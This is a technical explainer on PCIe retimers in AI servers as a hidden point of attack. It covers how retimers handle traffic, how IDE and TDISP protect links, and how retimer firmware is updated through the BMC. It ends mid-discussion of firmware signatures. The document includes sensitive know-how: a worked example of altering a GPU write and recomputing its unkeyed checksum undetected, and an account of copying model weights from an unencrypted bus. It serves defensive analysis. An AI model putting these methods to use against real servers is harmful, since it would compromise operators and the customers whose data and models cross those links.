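# PCIe retimers as a point of attack inside server links, and the protection given by IDE and TDISP

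## PCIe links and where retimers sit in them

PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard connection between a computer's processor and devices such as graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and solid-state drives. A PCIe retimer is a chip partway along this connection that recovers the data from a weakened signal and sends a clean copy onward. Server makers fit retimers because very fast electrical signals fade within a few tens of centimetres of circuit board.

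The retimer also matters for security because all traffic on the link passes through it, operators can update its firmware, and software normally does not detect it. An attacker who controls the retimer might therefore read or alter what a processor sends to a GPU, unless the two ends protect the traffic themselves. Two parts of the PCIe standard offer such protection. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets and detects changes to them. The TEE (trusted execution environment) Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the rules for attaching a device to a protected virtual machine.

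### How a write reaches a GPU

A PCIe path runs from a root port at the processor to an endpoint at the device. A switch between them may connect one port to several devices. A link joins two neighbouring ports, so a path through one switch has two links. Each link has one or more lanes, and a lane is two pairs of wires, one pair for each direction. A GPU in a server usually has sixteen lanes, written x16. PCIe 5.0 runs each lane at 32 billion transfers per second (32 GT/s), which gives an x16 link about 63 gigabytes per second each way.

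Every PCIe port has three protocol layers. When a program writes a value to an address that belongs to the GPU, the transaction layer at the root port builds a transaction layer packet (TLP). The packet has a header, which gives the kind of request, the length, the sender's identity and the destination address, followed by the data. The data link layer then numbers the packet and appends the LCRC, a 32-bit checksum that anyone can compute because the formula is public and uses no key. This layer keeps a copy of the packet until the neighbouring port acknowledges it. Finally, the physical layer scrambles the bits with a published pattern, distributes them across the lanes and drives them onto the wires. Scrambling helps the receiver keep time but does not keep the data secret.

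If the neighbouring port belongs to a switch, the switch undoes these steps, checks the LCRC and reads the address in the header. It picks the output port whose address range contains that address and sends the packet over the next link with a new sequence number and LCRC. The GPU's port unpacks the packet in the same way, and the value goes into GPU memory. The endpoint replies to a memory read but not to a memory write. GPUs fetch much of their bulk data themselves by sending read requests to the processor's memory.

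PCIe 6.0 introduced fixed-size blocks for traffic because it needs error correction that works only on such blocks, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Using A Retimer To Extend Reach For PCIe 6.0 Designs* explains. Like the LCRC in earlier versions, the checks on these blocks use no key. Both catch noise on the wire but don't protect against someone who changes a packet and recomputes the check.

### Why fast signals need help

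Copper wiring weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Samaan, Froelich and Johnson (2015), in *High-speed Serial Bus Repeater Primer*, give two causes. At high frequencies the current concentrates near the surface of the metal, so resistance rises with the square root of the frequency. The resin and glass of the board also absorb energy, roughly in proportion to frequency, and this is the larger loss at PCIe speeds. As a result, the sharp edges of each bit blur and spread into the bits that follow. Connectors and the plated holes between board layers also reflect part of the signal.

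Engineers state the loss in decibels (dB), where every 20 dB means a tenfold fall in voltage. PCIe 5.0 allows 36 dB from one chip to the other at 32 GT/s. Liu calculates in *PCI Express 5.0 Architecture Channel Insertion Loss Budget* that, with this loss, a swing of 800 millivolts at the source reaches the receiver as about 12.7 millivolts. The processor's package takes 9 dB of the budget, the add-in card 9.5 dB and the card connector 1.5 dB, which leaves 16 dB, less than half, for the main board. According to Liu, designers reserve 4 to 7 dB of that for heat, manufacturing variation and noise, so only about 9 to 12 dB is usable.

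According to Liu's figures, the loss allowance for the main board grew from 10.3 dB in PCIe 3.0 to 13.5 dB in PCIe 4.0 and 16 dB in PCIe 5.0, a rise of 31 percent and then 19 percent. But each step also doubled the data rate and the signal's frequency, which nearly doubled the loss per centimetre in the same material. On an unchanged board, the reach could therefore fall by up to a third at the first step and up to two fifths at the second.

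PCIe 6.0 doubled the rate again, to 64 GT/s, by using four voltage levels instead of two. Each symbol now carries two bits, so the frequency stays at 16 GHz. The levels are closer together, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 9 dB, and Semiconductor Engineering gives the new loss budget as 32 dB. *PCIe 6.0 A High Performance Interconnect for Storage Networking Challenges* (Mazumder, 2021) gives the design goal as a reach similar to that of PCIe 5.0, with at most two retimers on a link.

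One way to restore the lost distance is to use better board material. Do (2021), in *Choosing the Right Redriver or Retimer Device*, puts the cost of Megtron 6, a low-loss laminate, at about seven times that of the common FR4. NVIDIA used better board material in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, where PCIe 6.0 signals cross around 500 millimetres of board. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, attribute that reach to good transceivers, smoother copper and costlier insulating layers. The other way to restore distance is to put an active chip in the middle of the link.

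### Redriver, retimer and switch

A redriver is an analogue amplifier that boosts the high frequencies the board has weakened, without converting the signal into bits. It also amplifies noise. A retimer converts the signal into bits, stores them briefly and retransmits them with its own clock. Samaan and colleagues describe the result as two electrically independent sub-links. Each sub-link has its own full loss budget, so one retimer doubles the permitted reach.

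During link training, the ends of a link exchange known patterns to agree on speed, width and signal shaping. A redriver lets these patterns through, while a retimer reads them and takes part in the exchange. Texas Instruments (2021) gives a delay of about 100 picoseconds for a redriver and up to 64 nanoseconds for a retimer, and says the retimer solution costs 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

| | Redriver | Retimer | Switch |
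|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes part in link training | No, lets it pass | Yes, on both sides | Yes, separately at each port |
| Appears to software as a device | No | No | Yes |
| Reads packet addresses in normal work | No | No | Yes |

According to Morrison's *PCI Express Retimers vs. Redrivers*, the PCIe specification calls both redrivers and retimers "software-transparent". Retimers are a small exception, because a retimer announces itself during link training and the port can record its presence in a status register. That record is weak evidence about a tampered chip because it depends on the chip's own announcement.

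The first row of the table matters most for security. A redriver holds no bits that firmware could inspect or rewrite. A switch holds whole packets, but the operating system lists it and administrators know to account for it. A retimer also handles the data itself, but it does not appear on any list of PCIe devices.

### Where retimers sit in AI servers

Morrison, chief product officer of the retimer maker Astera Labs, lists three layouts that need a redriver or retimer from PCIe 4.0 onward: paths with more than one connector, paths over cables, and single-connector paths with more than 9.5 inches (24 centimetres) of main board. AI servers have many of all three, since their processors and GPUs often sit on separate trays, with risers (small boards that carry a slot away from the main board) or cables in between. In *How PCIe Retimers Keep High-Performance AI Infrastructure Connected*, Ullagaddi,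 also from Astera Labs, adds cables between racks and links between accelerators on custom boards.

Server documentation confirms this for several generations of machine. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists two Astera Labs PT5161L retimers on the motherboard tray of these eight-GPU servers, and the same model on the GPU tray. The corresponding guide for the DGX B200 (NVIDIA, 2025) also lists the part on both trays. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on GPUs that vanish from the host also shows retimer firmware in the GPU firmware bundle for the XE9680 server.

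Contrary to a common statement, not every fast PCIe link has a retimer. A link whose loss stays within the 36 dB budget complies without a retimer or redriver. Texas Instruments also sells redrivers for speeds above 16 gigabits per second, and its *DS320PR810RSCEVM* describes a riser card that carries sixteen lanes of PCIe 5.0 through four redriver chips at up to 32 gigabits per second. Do is therefore wrong to write that PCIe 4.0 and 5.0 require retimers for compliance and that redrivers lack the capability above 16 gigabits per second.

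Redrivers also exist for PCIe 6.0. The manual *PHISON PCIe Gen6 REDRIVER CARD* (2025) documents an x16 adapter card with eight redriver chips, but this does not establish that any AI server on sale relies on redrivers for its GPU links. Switching between redrivers and retimers may become easy. Astera Labs' *Aries PCIe Smart Retimers* advertises a PCIe 7.0 retimer with the same footprint as the company's redriver, so that a server maker can fit either chip to one board design.

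*GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) reports that the reference design for NVIDIA's GB200 racks needs neither switches nor retimers between processor and GPU, because both chips sit on one board. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), an NVIDIA presentation on the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, shows that the main traffic between them uses NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip connection, instead of PCIe. The tray still uses PCIe for network cards and drives. Norton's diagram labels no retimer on those links, but a block diagram can easily leave out a part that is invisible to software. Patel and colleagues also report that the largest cloud companies customise the design heavily, so retimer use may differ between data centres.

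It is less clear whether the eight-GPU servers built on NVIDIA's B300 use retimers. Kennedy (2025), in *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 Will Disrupt the PCIe Retimer*, predicted that the new GPU board would displace retimers and PCIe switches from other suppliers. NVIDIA's own DGX B300 seems to fit this prediction, because NVIDIA moved the network chips into the GPU tray and connected them directly to the GPUs over PCIe 6.0. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists switches and network chips but no retimer, and neither does the sample inventory in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* list one. However, these lists show only that no retimer receives firmware by that route.

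Lenovo's SR680a V4 uses the same eight-GPU B300 board and does have retimers. Lenovo's *Retimer board cable routing* shows a separate retimer board connected to the system board by eight signal cables. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the GPU model whether a server has retimers. That depends on how the server maker covered the distance between the boards, and it can differ between links in the same machine.

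### Security terms and three adversaries

One defence against a hostile retimer is authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key to encrypt data and attach a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. The tag can also cover fields that must stay readable, such as an address. An attacker who alters a packet can recompute its LCRC but cannot produce a matching MAC without the key.

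Attestation is signed evidence of what a component is and what firmware it runs. Typically, the component holds a private key that its manufacturer has certified. It signs a digest of its firmware together with a random number from the verifier, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier then compares the digest with a known good value. Attestation covers only the components that take part, so a GPU that attests to its own firmware gives no evidence about a retimer on its link.

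A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host's software, including the hypervisor that runs it. A customer can use one to process data on a rented server without trusting the operator's software. Extending this protection from the processor to a GPU means sending secrets over PCIe.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that administers the server. It has its own network connection and works even when the main processors are off. Lenovo's SR680a V4, for example, uses a BMC built on ASPEED's AST2600 chip. Operators use the BMC to monitor temperatures, control power and install firmware, including retimer firmware in some servers, so whoever controls it may be able to reach many other chips.

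An attacker can get a hostile device into a link in three ways, which call for different defences. One is to alter the firmware of the genuine retimer that the server maker fitted, for example through the BMC or at the supplier. The attacker does not need physical access to the server, and one successful method could reach thousands of servers. However, the altered firmware can do only what the chip's circuits allow, and a good signature check in the chip could prevent the change altogether.

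A substituted retimer is a different chip installed in place of the genuine one in the factory, in transit or during a repair. Its designer can give it any function, including recording traffic or rewriting packets at full speed. Signature checks in the original chip no longer help because that chip is gone. But the attacker has to obtain or make a working replacement and solder it into each target.

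An added interposer is an extra device inserted into a link where the server's design has none. It can work without a driver or other software on the server or the endpoint, as does an x16 retimer card sold by the test equipment maker Serial Cables, which has cable connectors on both sides, its own power input and a USB port for firmware updates. Because this kind of interposer regenerates the signal, it does not use up the loss budget and cause a link failure that would expose it. A server without retimers has no retimer to replace and no retimer firmware to alter, but an attacker can still add an interposer at its slots and cables. Where the processor and GPU share one board, as in the GB200, there is no connector between them, so the attacker would have to cut into the board.

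## What a retimer does to traffic and what a hostile one could do

Altered firmware, a substituted chip and an added interposer all put an attacker at the same point in the link, but altered firmware can use only the stock chip's circuits. The possible attacks therefore depend on what a stock retimer does with the bits and how much more its position in the link would allow.

### From a blurred signal to a clean copy

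The chip handles the two directions separately but in the same way. At the input, an equaliser boosts the high frequencies that the board has weakened, as a redriver does. Mohammadi's *Retimer Functions in PCIe Protocol Interface* shows a 14-inch (36-centimetre) board trace that weakens the signal by 20 dB at 8 GHz, and an equaliser setting that makes the combined response of trace and equaliser almost flat up to 4 GHz. A second equaliser uses the last few bits it has read to work out how much they still affect the voltage of the next bit, and subtracts that amount. It compensates for reflections from connectors, and according to Morrison it works just as well when neighbouring wires interfere.

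The chip then recovers the clock. A PCIe lane has no separate timing wire, so the retimer derives the timing from when the voltage changes and samples each bit near the middle of its slot. The data is now digital ones and zeros, free of noise from the first half of the link except where the noise was strong enough to flip a bit. The retimer forwards a flipped bit as a clean signal with the wrong value, and the check at the far port detects the error.

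The retimer then finds where each block of bits begins and aligns the lanes, whose signals arrive at slightly different times because their wires differ in length. Morrison puts the permitted difference on a PCIe 4.0 board at 1.6 nanoseconds, which is about 26 bits at 16 GT/s.

An elastic buffer, a small memory whose fill level can vary, then absorbs the difference between the sender's clock and the retimer's. Two clocks never run at exactly the same rate. If they differ by 100 parts per million on a 32 GT/s lane, the rates at which bits enter and leave the buffer differ by 3.2 million bits per second. The retimer removes filler from the stream before the buffer overflows and adds filler before it runs empty. Finally, the output driver sends the bits with fresh timing and shapes their edges to offset signal loss on the next stretch of the link.

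In *End-to-End System-Level Simulations with Retimers for PCIe Gen5 & CXL*, Chobanyan, Morrison and Alavi simulated the benefit of a retimer on a PCIe 5.0 link with 12 inches of low-loss main board and a riser card. They measured eye height, the voltage gap between a one and a zero at the receiver, and required at least 15 millivolts. Under the worst heat, humidity and board impedance, the eye height was 14.3 millivolts without a retimer. With a retimer on the riser, it was 40.6 millivolts on the processor's half of the link and 116.5 on the device's half.

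*Retimer mechanisms for in-band link management* (Das Sharma, 2022), a patent by an Intel engineer, describes the digital part of the chip in more detail. In its design, the retimer turns each lane's serial bits into parallel words, aligns and decodes them, removes the scrambling, buffers the result and encodes it again. A second, faster path bypasses most of this logic, and a selector sets which path feeds the output. Chips on sale may differ from this design, but the patent shows that a retimer designer may have good reasons to build a stage where the link's contents are plain, unscrambled data.

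### Two pseudo ports and two modes

A retimer has two pseudo ports, one facing the processor and one facing the device. Each has a transmitter and a receiver and can take part in link training like a real port. But a pseudo port has no data link layer or transaction layer, so a stock retimer does not number packets, acknowledge them or look up their addresses. The chip detects during training which side faces the processor, so a board designer can fit it either way round.

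PCI-SIG, the industry group that publishes the PCIe specification, allows at most two retimers on a link. Its main reasons are that each retimer alters the filler sequences that compensate for clock differences and takes time during equalisation, and a link can tolerate only a limited amount of either. *PCIe 7.0 Specification Bandwidth* (Das Sharma, 2023) lists the same maximum for PCIe 7.0. The limit may rise after that, since Verification Academy's *Breaking Bandwidth Barriers in the AI Era* announces a webinar on PCIe 8.0 retimers and a "Four-Retimer Aware" feature. The limit applies to each link separately, so a path through one switch can already contain four retimers, each handling everything that crosses its link.

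A retimer spends nearly all its time in forwarding mode, receiving symbols on one pseudo port and sending them out on the other. The specification requires it to leave the symbols unchanged, apart from a short list of exceptions. In execution mode, the retimer stops forwarding and generates the outgoing symbols itself, so no packets cross the link. It uses this mode mainly during equalisation, when each receiver requests different pulse shapes from the transmitter at the other end of its segment. The processor cannot choose the right shape for a receiver two segments away, so the retimer has to negotiate with each neighbour separately. Some electrical tests also use execution mode.

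Even a stock retimer therefore has circuits that generate training and test patterns, whose symbols the ports accept as coming from a neighbour. Generating a valid packet takes more logic, which forwarding and equalisation do not require.

### What a stock retimer may rewrite

The permitted changes concern ordered sets, short control patterns that the physical layers exchange among themselves. Programs never receive them as data.

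| Traffic | What the specification lets a retimer do |
|---|---|
| Training sequences that start a link or wake it | Discard those it needed to lock on to the signal |
| Training sequences in forwarding mode | Change certain fields, for example to announce its presence |
| Training sequences during equalisation | Replace them with its own |
| Skip sequences (clock filler) | Add or remove symbols and fill in its own parity bits |
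| Packets and acknowledgements | Forward them unchanged |

The skip sequence, or SKP, is the filler that keeps the elastic buffer from overflowing or running empty. A longer form, the Control SKP, also carries one parity bit for the data and one for each of two possible retimers, followed by a command field, a receiver number and an eight-bit payload, according to Efinix's *Control SKIP for Lane Margining at Receiver*. The parity bits help an engineer find the segment in which an error arose, but they cannot expose a hostile retimer, because the retimer writes its own parity bit.

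The processor's port can also use Control SKPs to communicate with the retimer over the link itself. Das Sharma's patent mentions their use for reading and writing a retimer's configuration registers and for manufacturers' private messages. It also proposes letting the retimer request retraining, a new equalisation or a lower speed, for instance if it overheats.

A retimer can influence a link's capabilities through the training fields. If it does not support the PCIe 6.0 packet format, it has to clear the bit that announces support, so that the two ends fall back to the older format. A hostile retimer could clear such a bit without any technical need. It could also stop forwarding traffic, or corrupt bits until the link slows down, since Mohammadi notes that ports automatically negotiate a lower data rate once errors pass a threshold. Altered firmware on a stock chip could do all of this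 without understanding the packets, provided it controls the relevant settings.

### How much data the chip holds

A retimer delays traffic very little, which limits how much data is inside the chip at any moment. A sixteen-lane PCIe 4.0 link carries about 31.5 gigabytes per second each way, so a retimer with a 64-nanosecond delay holds about 2,000 bytes in each direction, or a few packets. Newer chips are faster. Microchip's *XpressConnect PCIe 6.0 and CXL 3.1 Retimers* (2026) gives a delay under 12 nanoseconds, about 80 percent below the PCIe 6.0 specification.

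| x16 link | Rate each way | In transit at 64 ns | In transit at 12 ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0 | 31.5 GB/s | 2,016 bytes | 378 bytes |
| PCIe 5.0 | 63 GB/s | 4,032 bytes | 756 bytes |
| PCIe 6.0 (raw rate) | 128 GB/s | 8,192 bytes | 1,536 bytes |

These figures describe only the data passing through the retimer. They don't limit how much memory it could contain, because a designer could add storage beside the main path. A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, far more than any retimer needs to store for its ordinary work, and crosses a PCIe 5.0 x16 link in a little over two seconds.

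Altered firmware would also have trouble getting data out, because retimers usually have a slow management connection, such as I2C, a two-wire bus for short control messages. At one megabit per second, which is fast for I2C, sending 140 gigabytes would take about 13 days, while a 32-byte encryption key would take about a quarter of a millisecond. If the chip lets firmware see packet contents at all, an attacker who controls only the firmware would therefore do better to look for keys, passwords or single commands than to copy whole models.

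### What manufacturers disclose about inspection

Several manufacturers advertise diagnostic features that sound close to surveillance. Astera Labs' *Powering AI With Seamless Connectivity* lists a "built-in protocol analyzer" with link-state history and timestamps for its retimers. It also states that new firmware can add features, expose more diagnostics and "adjust protocol for misbehaving Endpoints". Microchip's *XpressConnect PCIe Gen 6 and CXL Retimer Family* lists pattern generation, logs and triggers for the link's training states, and the ability to inject errors in real time so that engineers can test how the rest of the system reacts.

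A link-state history records when a link trained, changed speed or recovered from an error. The chip can keep one just by recognising training sequences, which it must do anyway. Adjusting the protocol may also mean only lengthening a timeout during training, and Morrison lists "timeout adjustments" among the diagnostic tools of retimers. Error injection is closer to tampering because the chip deliberately changes the outgoing signal, but an error that leaves a packet with a wrong checksum only makes the receiver request the packet again.

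The product pages do not state whether the circuits can recognise a packet header, copy packet contents into memory that firmware can read, or change chosen bits and then correct the checksum.

The link's speed gives some reason to doubt that firmware alone could act on packets. Morrison writes that state machines, a microcontroller or both typically run the equalisers and the link training. If the microcontroller ran at 500 MHz, about 126 bytes would pass in each direction of a PCIe 5.0 x16 link during every clock cycle, far more than a small processor can examine. Firmware could act on packets only if the manufacturer had built fast matching or editing circuits for it to control. Whether shipped chips have such circuits is not public, so an operator cannot rule them out. The designer of a substituted chip could include them.

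### One altered write on an unencrypted link

Suppose a driver on the processor writes 4,096 to an address in the GPU to set the length of an upcoming copy. The write travels over an unencrypted link and passes through a hostile retimer with packet-editing circuits.

Scrambling does not hinder the attacker, because the sender combines the data with a published bit pattern. It uses XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The data byte 01001010 and the pattern 10011100 give 11010110 on the wire, and applying the same pattern again recovers 01001010. Each lane's pattern starts from a value that depends on the lane number, which the ports send during training. A stock retimer must record those numbers and keep its own pattern generator in step so that it can scramble correctly when it switches between forwarding and execution mode.

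The hostile retimer removes the pattern and finds a memory write with the right address in its header. It changes the data from 4,096 to 8,192 and leaves the packet's length and sequence number unchanged. It also replaces the LCRC, because the GPU's port computes the LCRC itself and would ask for the packet again if the two didn't match.

A three-bit checksum shows how easily an attacker can change a message and replace its checksum to match. The sender treats the message as a binary number, appends three zeros and divides by a fixed divisor, using XOR in place of subtraction. The remainder is the checksum. With the divisor 1011, the message 1101 has the checksum 001. If an attacker changes the message to 1001, the same division gives 110. The attacker sends 1001 with 110, and the receiver repeats the division, also gets 110 and does not detect the change.

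The attacker does not even need the whole message for this. The change flipped the bits marked in 0100, whose own remainder is 111, and the old checksum XOR 111 gives the new one:

001 XOR 111 = 110

The LCRC uses a 32-bit divisor, a fixed starting value and an inversion, but the same relation holds between packets of equal length. PCIe also has an optional end-to-end checksum, the ECRC, which stays with a packet through switches. It has no key either, so an attacker can recompute it the same way.

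The GPU's port now receives a well-formed packet with the expected sequence number and a correct LCRC. It stores 8,192 and returns an acknowledgement, which causes the processor's port to delete its copy of the original. No error counter rises at either end, but a MAC would reveal the change.

### Delayed, dropped and forged packets

An attacker can also do harm without changing any data. *Why IDE Security Technology for PCIe and CXL?* (Ying, 2021) lists "rogue" retimers among the devices that might inject, delete, reorder or observe packets. One of Ying's examples involves a flag, which a device often sets after writing a block of data to memory to show that the data is ready. If a hostile retimer delivers the flag before the data, the processor reads the old data in memory and treats it as the new result.

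Reordering, deleting or inserting packets requires more of the chip than changing one in place, because the ports at both ends of the link number the packets they send and acknowledge those they receive. A chip that inserts an extra packet has to renumber all later ones going to the receiver and translate the acknowledgements that come back. In effect, it needs a data link layer on each side, which a stock retimer doesn't have.

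A chip with that ability could also pose as the GPU. A packet's header contains the sender's identity in plaintext, and without authentication the processor cannot distinguish a genuine request from a forged one. Most servers have an IOMMU, which restricts which memory each device may access. It would apply the GPU's permissions to the forged request, so the attacker could read or overwrite any memory open to the GPU, but no other memory.

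### Packet checks in PCIe 6.0

PCIe 6.0 sends data in fixed-size blocks called flits, and checks on each flit replace the LCRC on each packet. A 256-byte flit has 236 bytes for packets, 6 for link information such as sequence numbers, 8 for a checksum over the preceding 242 bytes, and 6 for an error-correcting code. A long packet may span several flits, and several short packets may share one. When a check fails, the receiver requests the flit again instead of a single packet.

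To alter data undetected, a hostile retimer has to recompute both the error-correcting code and the checksum, using formulas that are public. The receiver applies the error-correcting code before it verifies the checksum, and the code can repair a few wrong bytes. If the retimer changed a single byte and left the code alone, the receiver would restore the original.

Das Sharma (2022) notes in *PCIe 6.0 Specification and Beyond Enabling Storage* that ports can use flit mode at lower data rates as well as at the highest. The checks that apply to a link therefore depend on the generation of its ports and retimers, even if the link runs at 32 GT/s.

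### Experiments in reading neural networks from a bus

Researchers have shown how much an observer can learn from unencrypted PCIe traffic, although they used laboratory equipment and models that are small by today's standards. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to recover a network's architecture, meaning its layers, their sizes and the connections between them. The assumed attacker owns one device containing the model and can watch both the PCIe link and the bus between the GPU and its memory. The attacker sees addresses and timing but no data, so the method would also work if the data were encrypted.

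The team obtained the size of each copy and the start and end of each GPU kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) from the PCIe link, and the volume of reads and writes and the pattern of reuse from the memory bus. One layer can launch more than ten kernels, and the team misidentified about 30 percent of kernels when it judged each by its own features. It therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to help identify an unclear one. With the recovered architecture, the team could craft inputs that fooled the victim model in 75.9 percent of attempts, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 percent without it.

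A retimer could have supplied only the PCIe half of that evidence, because traffic between a GPU and its own memory does not cross the link. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant because it used PCIe traffic alone and also read the data. The attacker is a customer who has bought a machine containing a licensed model and wants to copy the model. The team placed a commercial protocol analyser between the processor and the GPU and recorded the packets while the model classified one image.

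Interpreting the traffic was harder than recording it, because NVIDIA does not publish the format of its GPU commands, the traffic contains no layer labels, and replies often arrive out of order. Only 1 to 2 percent of the captured packets were useful. Before the attack, Zhu and colleagues ran models they knew, worked out the command headers and built a database that linked each GPU kernel to a type of layer. During the attack, they matched replies to requests by the tag that PCIe puts in both, discarded the irrelevant packets and looked up the kernels in the database. The weights were in the data that the processor had sent to the GPU.

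The tests covered three image classifiers (an MNIST network, a VGG and a ResNet) on three NVIDIA cards, from the GT 730 to the RTX 2080 Ti. Reconstructing a model took 5 to 17 minutes, and each copy had the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images. This is strong evidence that someone who can read an unencrypted link can copy a model completely. It is weaker evidence that a retimer could do so, because the analyser had room to store millions of packets, which were processed afterwards on another computer.

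In a present-day AI server, the weights cross the link mainly when the server loads the model and then stay in GPU memory, so an observer has to be recording during loading to capture them. Prompts and answers cross the link continually.

The threat has outlasted the hardware of 2020. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes to protect models by disguising their layout in GPU memory, still includes a Hermes-style snooping device in its threat model. It argues that reconstructing a model depends on AI software storing weights in large unbroken blocks and transferring layers in order. Breaking up the layout would make reconstruction harder, but the weights would still cross the link unencrypted. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) names encryption of PCIe traffic as a possible remedy.

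### An inline filter that rewrites packets

The snooping experiments were passive. *DMAArmor*, a 2026 poster by Li, Li and colleagues from the NDSS security conference, describes a device that also alters traffic, though for defence. The device is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. It sits directly in front of hardware that the server does not trust and is meant to stop malicious hardware from reading or overwriting the server's memory.

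The FPGA checks every packet to and from the device against a set of rules, then accepts, logs, modifies or drops it. An added operating system module updates the FPGA on which memory buffers the device may currently use. The FPGA returns zeros for reads outside those buffers and drops writes outside them. It also translates the addresses in permitted requests and blanks unused bytes in certain writes, because some Intel processors could leak internal data in those bytes.

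A hostile interposer would want these same powers, and the design needs no change to the device's driver or firmware. However, the poster reports no measurements. Li and colleagues leave performance and compatibility with a wide range of devices to future work, and they do not give a link speed or width. Their diagram shows a full PCIe endpoint on one side of the FPGA and a full root port on the other, with the filter between them. *DMAArmor* is thus evidence that inline rewriting is a workable design for a purpose-built device, but it provides little evidence about what new firmware could do on a stock retimer.

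None of these projects used a retimer as the attacking device. Ying raises the possibility of a rogue retimer but describes no actual case.

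## How retimer firmware is stored, updated and checked

An attacker who wants to alter a genuine retimer has to change the firmware it loads at startup. That firmware is usually stored on the same board in a small, separate flash or EEPROM chip (rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power). In servers from several makers, the BMC can write to this memory. The retimer's security therefore depends on how the firmware is checked after it is downloaded from the server maker and before the retimer runs it.

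### From external memory to the running chip

Retimer manufacturers describe much the same arrangement. Astera Labs' *Aries PCIe/CXL Smart DSP Retimers* (2025) says that the firmware is loaded from flash or EEPROM and that the retimer is managed over I2C or its faster successor, I3C. Marvell's *Alaska P Gen6 16L PCIe Retimer* shows a microcontroller on the chip, which can take its settings from flash or EEPROM. Broadcom's *PCIe Gen6 and CXL 3.1 Retimer* (2024) shows an external EEPROM and lists a start-up program in the chip's read-only memory (ROM) that loads the firmware.

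Chen (2026), in *[PATCH v3] ARM*, adds the retimer memory of Meta's Anacapa server board to the hardware description that the board's BMC uses. EEPROM chips on two of the BMC's I2C buses store the retimer configurations. Judging by their part number, each chip holds 256 kilobytes, which is enough for settings and a small program but not for recorded traffic.

Firmware in external memory takes effect only when the retimer loads it. coreboot's *USB4 Retimers*, which covers similar chips on USB4 connections, notes that an operating system needs a way to switch the retimer off and on after an update. Until the retimer loads the new firmware, the version in memory can differ from the version that is running. Reinstalling the operating system does not rewrite this memory. If a cloud provider rents the same physical server to successive customers, altered retimer firmware would remain from one customer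 to the next unless the provider checked or replaced it.

### A retimer update on the DGX H100

NVIDIA's DGX H100 illustrates most of the steps in updating retimer firmware. Customers download an archive from NVIDIA's support portal containing one firmware package for the motherboard tray and another for the GPU tray. NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray* describes the administrator's next steps.

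The administrator runs nvfwupd, NVIDIA's update tool, and gives it the package, the BMC's network address, and a user name and password. The tool contacts the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, in which each updatable component has its own address. The two motherboard retimers are PCIeRetimer_0 and PCIeRetimer_1, and the administrator updates each separately. The BMC starts an update task, which the tool tracks until it finishes. The new firmware takes effect only after a separate activation step.

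NVIDIA's July 2026 release lists firmware version 2.07.19 for these two Astera Labs PT5161L chips and gives an update time of about two minutes each. Its December 2025 release, *Version 25.12.2*, lists the same firmware version. Other server makers update retimers in a similar way. Lenovo's *BMC shall provide Retimer card firmware update* documents a Redfish request in which the administrator selects retimer cards by number.

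NVIDIA's instructions do not cover what happens inside the BMC, but OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for these controllers, provides one example. Its *eeprom device code updater* adds an updater for retimers with an external EEPROM. The developers tested it in April 2025 on Meta's Harma board, where it updated a PT5161L from version 1.31.23 to 2.8.19 in 46 seconds.

According to OpenBMC's *eeprom_device.cpp*, the updater uses a selector to give the BMC access to the EEPROM, writes the image, and then releases the EEPROM. The retimer takes no part in the write, so with this design a signature check inside the retimer could refuse to run a bad image at the next start but could not keep it out of the EEPROM.

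### Updates that change how links behave

Retimer updates are routine maintenance and can affect whether a GPU stays connected. On Dell's XE9680 servers, one or more GPUs may disappear from the host, and the log records that the GPU "has fallen off the bus". Dell associates these errors with retimers and poor signal integrity. In a notice last revised in May 2026, it recommends a firmware bundle with retimer version 2.10.42 for servers with H100 or H200 GPUs. The server has to be on during the update and needs a full power cycle afterwards.

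Dell writes that the new firmware helps prevent the fault but gives no failure rates from before or after the update. The notice is still good evidence that firmware affects link stability. If malicious firmware disconnected a GPU, an operator might well mistake the disconnection for a signal problem.

ASUS's *How to update ESC8000A-E13P retimer FW*, from August 2026, describes a milder fault, in which old retimer firmware combined with old BMC firmware could lead to overestimated temperatures and very high fan speeds.

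No single version number shows that a retimer is up to date. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* and NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.1*, an earlier release for the same server, list different firmware for its two trays:

| Server and location | Retimer firmware | Listed in |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100/H200, motherboard tray | 2.07.19 | July 2026 |
| DGX H100/H200, GPU tray | 2.7.20 | July 2026 |
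| DGX B200, motherboard tray | 2.07.19 | July 2026 |
| DGX B200, GPU tray | 2.20.20 | December 2025 |
| Dell XE9680 with H100 or H200 | 2.10.42 | May 2026 |

All four NVIDIA entries concern the PT5161L. An operator with a mixed fleet therefore needs a list of expected versions for each server model and tray, and has to get it from the server makers.

### What authenticates the image on its way

Two signatures can protect a firmware update, one on the package and one on the firmware inside it. *Standard FW update package structure* (Williams and Kodihalli, 2021) discusses a network card for which the BMC rejects any package not signed with a key the system trusts, and the card rejects any firmware not signed by the card's manufacturer. The distinction matters most when an attacker controls the BMC, because the attacker can then skip the package check, while a check in the card's own hardware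 still applies.

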